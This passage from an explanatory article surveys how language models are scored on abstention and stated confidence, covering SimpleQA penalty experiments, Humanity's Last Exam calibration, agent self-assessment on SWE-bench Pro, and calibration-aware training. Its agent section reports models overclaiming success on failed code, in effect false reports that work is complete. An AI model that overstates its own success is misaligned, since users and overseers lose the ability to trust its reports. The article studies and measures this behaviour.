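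Kalai and colleagues chose the reward version because it is easier to understand, and a small trial with penalties gave similar scores. The wording can still affect a model's behavior even when the incentive is identical. Moon gave small open models the 75% rule in several forms. The models abstained on 20% of questions with the wording above, on 24% when the rule stated point penalties, and on 35% and 10% with two paraphrases.

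Repeating a question at several penalties also gives some information about a model's confidence, which a single fixed penalty can't do. If a model answers at a penalty of 3 and abstains at 9, its confidence should lie between 75% and 90%, but only if it follows the rule.

### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They wanted to know which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. With this method, the model answers a question twice and checks whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't.

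They ran the models with and without this consistency check, and with the rule hidden or stated. Each cell below shows the score without the check, then the score with it.

| Model | Hidden rule, accuracy | Hidden rule, penalty 1 | Stated rule, accuracy | Stated rule, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
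| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With the rule hidden, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. But it also cut the share of wrong answers, calculated as accuracy minus the penalty-1 score, from 28% to 9% for Gemini and from 47% to 15% for Grok. With the rule stated, the check improved every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9.

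Two features of the experiment weaken the comparison. First, the check also raised every model's score when the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without stating it, so the penalty rewards the check even when it is unstated. Second, when the stated penalty was zero, abstaining would have been pointless, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers. That gained one or two points, and a developer could use the same method to raise accuracy under a hidden rule. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can't switch between the two methods unless it knows the penalty.

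Stating the rule had an effect even without the check. It raised Grok's score at a penalty of 1 from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. It also raised Claude's accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46, because Claude had declined about a third of the questions when it wasn't told to guess.

The models did badly at higher penalties. The table shows their scores with the rule stated and no check. Moon quotes the figures in the last two columns from the article's supplementary data.

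| Model | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| Never answering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored lower than a model that never answers would. Ranking the models by score at a penalty of 9 reverses their ranking by accuracy. The researchers used default settings and didn't equalize costs, so the table is a poor guide to which company's model is best.

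Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one. The models still abstained far too little. With a penalty of 9, a model should answer only if it is at least 90% confident. But the scores imply that at most about three quarters of any model's answers were right, assuming that no model gave more right answers under this rule than when told to guess.

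Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as overconfidence. But a model could also get a negative score by judging its confidence correctly and then ignoring the threshold, and it's impossible to tell from the scores alone which happened.

### Abstaining without following the threshold

Moon's November 2026 study tried to separate them. It tested OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. All 12 versions scored below zero under the stated rule at a threshold of 75%.

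Moon then added one line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows what share of 500 factual questions the models abstained on, on average.

| Prompt | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed abstention, which fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points, although under the rule it should rise with the threshold. An evaluator who looked only at the 91% might have concluded that the models were following the rule.

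Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, but it didn't rise from 24% either. Moon also tested larger and different open models, including four that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line present. Their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

The decisions on individual questions were also often inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold should also decline it at 90%. Without the extra line, the models broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the final version of OLMo 3 did so on 40%. For those questions, we can't reliably infer the model's confidence from its answers at different penalties. Moon notes two possible explanations. The stated threshold might itself change a model's confidence, and some decisions may be close to random.

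With the extra line, the decisions were almost always consistent. A model could be following the rule if it estimated that nearly all its answers were less than 50% likely to be right, but that estimate would have been badly wrong. A simple filter, described below, selected 46% of the questions as worth answering at the 50% threshold, and the models answered 71% of those correctly.

In another test, the models did not have to judge their own confidence. Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, gave the scoring rule, and asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.04. A model that responds gradually around the right threshold would also score below 1, but Moon calculated that one such response would still score 0.22. The result is clearest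 for OLMo 3, because Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own estimate of whether the answer was correct as to the stated probability.

Fine-tuning helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 30%, a threshold not included in the training, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50%. A version trained at four thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose, but at 75% it still scored no better than never answering. Both versions were also sensitive to prompt wording. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions they answered at the 75% threshold from 5% or less to more than 90%.

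### Other studies of stated stakes

Frontier models respond to the threshold more than Moon's small models do, but several studies have found that larger models still respond too weakly.

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multiple-choice questions with stated rewards and penalties. In one version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. Yet on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When a wrong answer carried no penalty, they were too cautious and still refused some questions.

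The same models did much better in a guessing game with the same payoffs, where knowledge couldn't help. When refusing was always the best choice, they refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently do the arithmetic but failed to apply it while also answering a question.

To help the models, Wu and colleagues split the task into three separate prompts: answer the question, estimate the confidence, then weigh the reward against the penalty. With a penalty of 8 on GPQA, this raised the average score from −3.47 to −1.31, still well below the score of zero that a model would get by refusing every question. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt made little difference. In one sampled reply, the model had 95% confidence, which made answering worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points, but it didn't do this calculation and reasoned that the potential loss outweighed the potential gain.

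Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. They used questions from GPQA, school mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, and told the models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Abstention barely changed across the range, and the models kept answering almost every question. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide made no noticeable difference.

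This result is worse than the one for the four frontier models on SimpleQA, which abstained more as the stakes rose. The kind of question may explain part of the gap, since a model may detect that it can't recall a name more easily than it detects an error in its physics. The prompts also differed. The SimpleQA prompt gave the threshold as a percentage, whereas Wang and colleagues stated a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold.

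Both lines of research include GPT-5-mini. On SimpleQA, it went from declining most questions to answering nearly all of them when told to guess. It seems to respond much more to a plain request to guess than to the size of a penalty.

Other studies that Moon reviews fit this pattern. Kim and Jung (2026) found that an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. Zong and colleagues (2026) found that models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. In an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues (2026), large models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%.

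Across these studies, models adjusted to the stated stakes much less than they should have to maximize their expected score, and mentioning abstention affected their answers more than the specific number stated with it. The results conflict on whether frontier models adjust at all. The newest frontier models tested date from late 2025, and more recent ones may do better.

The case for open rubrics rests on incentives, and none of this refutes it. A developer whose model ignores the threshold gets a low score and so has a reason to fix the model. But the easiest fix is to make the model abstain whenever a prompt mentions abstaining. On SimpleQA, a model that did this would have outscored all four frontier models at penalties of 3 and 9. Moon therefore recommends that evaluators report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

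### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't follow a threshold reliably, a separate program can apply it. The model answers every question, and the program withholds any answer whose estimated probability of being right is below the threshold. Raising the threshold then can't increase the number of answers given.

Wang and colleagues did this using the confidence each model stated beside its answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, it improved the scores of all ten models. After scaling for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. Every model still scored below zero because its stated confidence was much too high. This undercuts the paper's suggestion that the models know how uncertain they are but fail to act on it.

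Moon's filter corrects for this overconfidence. In a new chat, it prompts the model to judge whether the proposed answer is true or false and takes the probability the model assigns to "true". It then adjusts that probability using questions with known answers. The table compares the filter with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions. Scores are averaged over the 12 small models and use the penalty scale, on which never answering earns zero.

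| Threshold | "I abstain" line: answered | "I abstain" line: score | Filter: answered | Filter: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 0.05 | 46% | 0.18 |
| 75% | 9% | 0.03 | 17% | 0.05 |
| 90% | 8% | −0.05 | 4% | 0.01 |

The filter responds to the threshold as it should and is clearly better at 50%. At 75% the difference could be due to chance. At 90% the filter is slightly ahead, mainly because it answers so few questions.

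These results make the filter look better than it would on a different collection of questions, because Moon adjusted it on questions from the same collection as the test. When he adjusted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, it answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and scored below both the "I abstain" line and never answering. When he adjusted it on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, it was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at the 50% threshold. Without any adjustment, it also scored below never answering.

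Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) ran into the same limit with a more elaborate filter in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They used Qwen3-14B to answer 2,000 trivia questions and trained a second copy of the model on 8,000 examples to recognise its correct answers. Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, this selector released answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter like Moon's released answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong.

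On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, the selector again beat the simpler filter but scored lower than never answering would have. Terven and colleagues had trained and adjusted both methods only on trivia questions. They also tried training the answering model with rewards that depended on the threshold, but this brought no consistent gain within their small computing budget.

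Applying the threshold outside the model thus ensures that it is followed, but estimating confidence remains a problem. This method needs labelled questions like those users will ask, and an extra query for each answer. For OLMo 3, 100 labelled questions were too few for a positive score at the 75% threshold, but 200 were enough.

### When nobody states a penalty

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so questions without one are closer to ordinary use. This is a serious limitation, because a model could adjust correctly to every stated penalty and still make things up when a user asks a question without stating one.

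Stating the rule can change a model's behaviour substantially. The final version of OLMo 3 abstained on 12% of questions when they stated no rule and on 70% when they stated the 75% rule. In the SimpleQA experiment, at a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 0.22 with the rule stated and 0.02 with it hidden. The score with the rule hidden is a better guide to what users get.

Unlike a stated penalty, a hidden one can also test whether a model can tell how serious an error would be. Evaluators would have to set a different penalty for each question to test this, and Kalai and colleagues concede that assessing different harms is difficult.

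Evaluators can use both formats by asking each question without stating a penalty, scoring the answers at several penalties at no extra cost, and then asking it again with each penalty stated. The first answers show how the model behaves by default, and the later ones show whether it can adjust to the penalty. Stating the penalties costs more because each one requires a new set of answers. The four-model experiment cost $2,779 in total, including the consistency checks and grading.

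Stated penalties are most realistic when a business builds a product on a model, because the business can add the same rule before every user's question. A pharmacy could set a high threshold once, so that its customers never need to state one. Because models have responded weakly to such numbers so far, the pharmacy would be safer applying the threshold with a filter outside the model, provided it first tested the filter on its own customers' questions.

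## Stated confidence in Humanity's Last Exam and in agent tasks

A model's choice to answer or abstain gives only a range for its confidence, and only if the model follows the stated penalty. An evaluator can instead ask the model for the probability that its answer is correct. Evaluators do this with Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built HLE with nearly 1,000 subject experts and described it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

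### How HLE measures confidence

The developers rejected questions that leading models could already answer, so initial accuracy was close to zero by design. Evaluators prompt each model for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Another model then compares the answer with the reference solution.

To compute the calibration error, evaluators sort the answers into bins of similar stated confidence. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence c and the share of right answers a. They square the gaps, weight each by the share of answers in its bin, w, and take the square root of the total:

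calibration error = √( Σ w × (c − a)² )

A model that states 90% confidence on every question and answers 5% correctly has a calibration error of 85 percentage points. The earliest models had errors about that large, and most were above 70 points.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |
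| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |

In late November 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard answered 54.8% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 39. The runner-up answered 46.5% correctly, with a calibration error of 20. The leaderboard ranks models by accuracy, so calibration does not affect their positions.

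Some of the improvement in calibration error follows automatically from higher accuracy. A model that always claims 94% confidence has an error of 89 points when it is right 5% of the time and 39 points when it is right 55% of the time. The leader could therefore have stated near-certainty about every answer. The runner-up could not have, because calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which means its average confidence was at most about 67%.

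### Comparing stated confidence with random numbers

OpenAI's o3 had a much lower calibration error than earlier models when it came out in April 2025. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether its stated confidence was informative by keeping the models' answers but replacing each confidence with a random number from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
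|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |

Random numbers did much better than three of the models, and o3 was not significantly better than random. Han and colleagues plotted o3's confidence against its accuracy and found no strong relation. On a test where most answers are wrong, a model can reduce its calibration error just by stating lower confidence.

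The wording of the prompt also affects calibration. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, o3 was right about 97% of the time but stated an average confidence of 84%, and its calibration error was 24. When Han and colleagues asked it to explain its confidence score, the error fell to 9, even though o3 gave no explanation.

### Zero calibration error without information

A model with o3's accuracy could have had a calibration error of almost zero by claiming 20% confidence on every question. Its developer would only need to measure the accuracy once and attach that number to every answer. Like a flat 1.8% forecast for Finley's tornadoes, the number would be well calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

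Honest probabilities also bring the calibration error to zero in the long run, so at best they match this trick. On a finite test they can score worse. Suppose a model has stated 70% on nine questions and got six right, and is certain of the tenth answer. If it honestly states 100%, the 70% bin's accuracy stays at 67%. If it states 70% instead, the bin has seven right answers out of ten and no calibration error. A model that answers each question separately can't do this, but a developer who adjusts the confidences after seeing the results can.

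The Brier score doesn't have this defect, because it also rewards resolution, the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. In the meteorologist Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition, the score is base uncertainty plus a calibration term (also called reliability) minus resolution. For binned answers, the calibration term is the square of HLE's calibration error.

In this example, a model answers 100 questions, half of which it finds easy and half hard. It gets 45 of the 50 easy ones right and 5 of the 50 hard ones. Overall accuracy is 50%, so the base uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The table compares four ways of stating confidence in the same answers.

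| Stated confidence (easy, hard) | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90%, 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 100%, 60% | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 100%, 95% | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

Calibration error gives the same score to the model that always says 50% and the one that states its exact accuracy on each half. It also ranks the 50% model above the one that says 100% and 60%, although the latter at least shows which answers are more likely to be wrong. The Brier score ranks the 50% model lower in both pairs.

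HLE's published figures don't include resolution, so they don't show whether the leader's stated confidence is useful. Its base uncertainty is about 0.25 and its calibration term is 0.39², or about 0.15. Its Brier score is better than that of a model that always states 55% confidence only if its resolution is above 0.15, which is over half of the possible maximum. The runner-up's resolution only has to exceed 0.04.

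### Why ranking measures miss overconfidence

AUROC, the last column in the table, is the AUC-ROC measure from the section on cutoffs. Applied to stated confidence, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Only the order of the confidences affects AUROC. In the last three rows of the table, confidence is higher on the easy questions than on the hard ones, so all three rows get 0.90, including the model with 95% confidence on questions it gets wrong nine times out of ten. A user who trusted any answer with at least 90% confidence would accept every wrong answer from that model.

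AUROC can still be a reasonable measure for a user with past results, who could learn that this model's answers at 95% stated confidence are right 10% of the time and set the threshold between 95% and 100%. Users without such data have to take the stated confidence at face value.

### Agents that overestimate their success

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. Coding benchmarks run tests on the finished work and record a pass or a fail. What the agent reports about its work doesn't affect the score, so an agent that declares a bug fixed gets the same mark as one that submits the same code but admits it isn't sure. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that benchmarks offer only limited support for measuring agents' uncertainty alongside their success.

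*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which asks for substantial changes to real software. A second copy of each model then read the task and the finished code and estimated the chance that the code was correct. The last column of the table, which isn't from the study, gives the Brier score a model would get by stating its actual success rate on every task.

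| Model | Actual success | Estimated success | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

All three models did far worse than the constant forecast, and they mostly erred by overestimating the chance of success. Across all the ways of asking, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

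For a user who relies on such reviews, this amounts to a false report that the work is complete. With the standard prompt, a user who accepted all code rated at 70% or more would have let through 72% of the failures. One reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix for a library catalogue's search, but the fix failed. When the prompt told the reviewer to look for bugs instead, it noticed that a later step would drop the new field from the results and lowered its estimate to 25%.

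The instruction to look for bugs reduced the share of failures rated at 70% or more from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad code by almost the same amount. For the other two models, the estimates fell further on bad code than on good code, though neither difference was statistically significant.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked models to estimate their chance of success before and during the work. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before starting averaged 99%. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. But they fell by similar amounts on tasks it solved and tasks it failed, so the drop was a poor warning of failure.

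A simple correction can lower calibration error without making the estimates any better at separating successes from failures. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into ones that match past results, cut GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58, which on 100 tasks is too close to 0.5 to rule out chance. The corrected estimates are close to a constant forecast of 35%.

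The reviewers could read the code but not run it, so an agent that tests its own work might judge that work more accurately. The study is also small, with as few as 22 successes for one model, and newer models may be less overconfident. But gaps of 34 to 55 percentage points are too large to be explained by chance.

### Does pass-or-fail grading cause the overclaiming?

Pass-or-fail tests don't catch overclaiming, since they don't cover the agent's report. It is harder to say whether they also cause it. Exaggerating doesn't raise the agent's score, just as a forecaster scored on accuracy has no reason to prefer 100% to 70%. A developer who keeps the agent with the highest pass rate therefore neither rewards nor punishes overclaiming. The incentive changes when a person or another model reads the report to decide whether to accept the work, because a confident report may then help get bad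 work accepted.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence on training. It compares three versions of a small model with 3 billion parameters: one without tools, one with tools, and one also trained to use the tools through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The table gives each version's average confidence in its answers to the questions that all three got wrong.

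| Questions and tool | No tools | Tools | Tools and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, web search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA, web search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 mathematics, running code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500, running code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

The search training rewarded answers that matched the reference, regardless of confidence, and the model became more confident in its wrong answers. Training with code had the opposite effect. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Search results are noisy and can make a wrong answer look well supported, whereas a program that crashes or prints an unexpected number reveals a mistake.

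Training on success alone did not always raise confidence, which was already very high before this training. So the study doesn't support the view that right-or-wrong scoring is the main cause of overclaiming, though it covers only one small model and the two tools came with different questions. Adding a reward for accurate confidence reduced the search agents' calibration error by up to 68%.

### Scoring confidence throughout a task

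An agent works in steps, so its chance of success changes as it goes. A user may want to know that chance early enough to intervene. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes combining the confidences from all the steps into one number, such as the last step's confidence or the average, and using it to compute a calibration error or Brier score.

Averaging an agent's reports before scoring them can reward exaggeration. Suppose an agent starts with a 50% chance of success, and its first step will reveal whether the chance is really 80% or 20%. If it is 80%, honest reports of 50% and 80% average 65%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.18. Reporting 100% at the second step raises the average to 75% and improves the expected score to 0.16. Scoring only the last report avoids this but ignores the earlier ones.

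Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, instead score every step against the final outcome and then average the scores:

trajectory score = Σ wₜ × S(qₜ, X)

Here qₜ is the probability of eventual success that the agent reports at step t, X is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and S is any strictly proper score. The weights wₜ are positive and fixed in advance. By default they fall steadily, for example 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for a four-step task. Honest reports have the best expected score at each step, and therefore in total. In the example above, with the Brier score and equal weights, honest reports score 0.205 and exaggerated ones 0.225, where lower is better.

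The paper's main experiment used 201 runs of Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, on customer-service tasks from Tau2-Bench. The model's stated confidences clustered around 90%, 95% and 100%. Raghu and colleagues scored these confidences before and after Platt scaling, using the log score at each step. AUROC changed by 0.01, about 0.3 standard errors, so chance could easily explain the difference. The trajectory score improved by 5.67, about 43 standard errors.

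Before the correction, the stated confidences scored 5.66 below a forecast that always gave the average success rate, and afterwards they scored 0.008 above it. The model had therefore been badly overconfident, and even the corrected confidences carried almost no information about which runs would succeed. AUROC was nearly the same before and after, so it could not show the overconfidence. Much of the improvement probably comes from the log score's heavy penalties for near-certain claims on failed runs.

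The work also appears in the ICML 2026 programme as *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*. Both versions address another gap in agent evaluations, where many runs hit a step limit before they have a result. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, 145 of 308 usable runs hit the limit. These runs were three times as long as the finished ones, but the model's stated confidence was almost the same in both groups. An evaluator who drops the unfinished runs probably leaves out the hardest tasks.

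Ideally, the evaluator would estimate how likely each interrupted run was to succeed, for example by letting it continue many times, and weight the two possible scores accordingly. A simpler method counts every interrupted run as a failure. On WebShop this raised the average score from −0.82 to −0.66 even though the agent had not done any better, because the corrected confidences were mostly low and low confidence scores well when a run is counted as a failure. This method also changes what an honest agent should report, from the chance of eventual success to the chance of success within the limit.

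All the experiments used one model in one agent setup, so they show that the measures can disagree but not how often they do. The score also works only for tasks that end in clear success or failure, which excludes tasks with partial credit.

### Scoring the answer and the confidence together

As with numeric answers, a model that is always wrong can get a perfect Brier score of 0 by always giving 0% confidence. A model that is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence gets a worse score, 0.25. In May 2026, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues argued in *ECUASn* that evaluators should not compare systems by the Brier score or AUROC of their confidence unless the systems gave the same answers, because each system's answers determine the outcomes its confidence is scored against.

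The alternative, ECUAS, is based on what users do with an answer. A user accepts an answer if the stated chance of error is below some limit, and otherwise rejects it. The penalty is 1 for accepting a wrong answer, 0 for accepting a right one, and equal to the user's limit for rejecting an answer. ECUAS averages these penalties over users with different limits, and a parameter n sets how much weight each limit gets.

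With n = 1, all limits have equal weight. For open questions with a very large number of possible answers, a right answer with stated confidence q then scores (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores 1 + q², where lower is better. The average is therefore the Brier score plus the error rate. The model that is always wrong now scores 1, and the one that is right half the time scores 0.75.

Setting n = 0 gives more weight to cautious users. The penalty is 1 − q for a right answer and 1 − q − ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so a wrong answer at 99% confidence has a penalty of 4.6, compared with just under 2 when n = 1. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. As n grows, ECUAS approaches the ordinary error rate.

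They tried it on 455 trivia questions whose answers they had checked by hand. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with three sources of confidence.

| Source of confidence | Error rate | ECUAS, n = 0 | ECUAS, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave to the words of its answer | 6.4% | 0.213 | 0.121 |
| Probability of "true" when asked to check the answer | 6.4% | 0.449 | 0.117 |
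| Confidence stated beside the answer | 5.9% | 0.503 | 0.113 |

Stated confidence is the best source at n = 1 and the worst at n = 0. The differences at n = 1 are tiny, since the half-point gap in error rate comes from about two questions. The gap at n = 0 is much larger, so stated confidence was clearly a poor choice for cautious users.

ECUAS is itself a proper scoring rule, so the criticism is of scoring confidence without the answer, not of proper scoring rules in general. Evaluators still have to choose n, and that choice can reverse the ranking, much as the size of a fixed penalty can.

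### Credit for probability on "I don't know"

Burns (2025) makes a more basic objection in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*. Suppose two models both give 40% to the right option in a multiple-choice question that also offers "I don't know", but one puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", while the other puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know". Burns considers the first model more dangerous. Burns wants to reward trustworthy behaviour, whereas proper scores are designed to elicit accurate probabilities of events.

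His Distributional Correctness Score uses the probabilities that the model gives to all the options:

score = (probability on the right option − probability on wrong options) × (1 − probability on "I don't know")

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a model that always abstains scores 0. The first model scores −0.19 and the second 0.12. Burns adapted 12 benchmarks to this score and tested six models. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The best score on any benchmark was 0.19, from a model that was 67.8% accurate on that benchmark.

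The score isn't proper. Suppose a model estimates that one of two options has a 70% chance of being right. Reporting 70% and 30% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.16, while reporting 100% for the likelier option gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The best report puts everything on the likeliest option if its chance is above one half, and everything on "I don't know" if it is below. A model trained to maximize this score would therefore learn the same behaviour as under AA-Omniscience's penalty of 1, with no incentive to report anything between certainty and abstention.

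A negative score is also weaker evidence of hallucination than Burns suggests. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question and honestly gives each option 25% scores −0.5, whichever option is right. It could score 0 by moving all its probability to "I don't know". But "I don't know" can never be the right answer, so no outcome can show whether 39% was the correct probability to give it.

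## Training on right-or-wrong rewards, with and without a Brier term

Training experiments show most clearly how a hit rate affects a model's stated confidence, because a training reward changes the model directly, while a benchmark score changes it only if a developer acts on the score.

Developers train reasoning models on practice questions, adjusting the models so that answers with higher rewards become more likely. For questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In GRPO, the most common algorithm in the studies below, the model answers each question several times, and training favours answers with rewards above the average for that question.

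If the model also states a confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p whatever q is. Training may still change q as a side effect of other changes to the model, but the reward does not favour values of q closer to p.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42%, and average stated confidence rose from 93% to 99%. Calibration error fell from 0.76 to 0.57, but only because the model was right more often. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50).

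### Adding a Brier term

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed subtracting the Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = X − (q − X)²

Here X is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, analyses its own uncertainty and then states its confidence.

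The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. To make some answers uncertain, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They separately trained the same model on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table also includes an alternative that takes more compute, in which a second model learns to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right. Calibration error here is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bins.

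| Training questions | Method | Familiar tasks: accuracy | Familiar tasks: calibration error | New tasks: accuracy | New tasks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | No training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
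| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLVR and second model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

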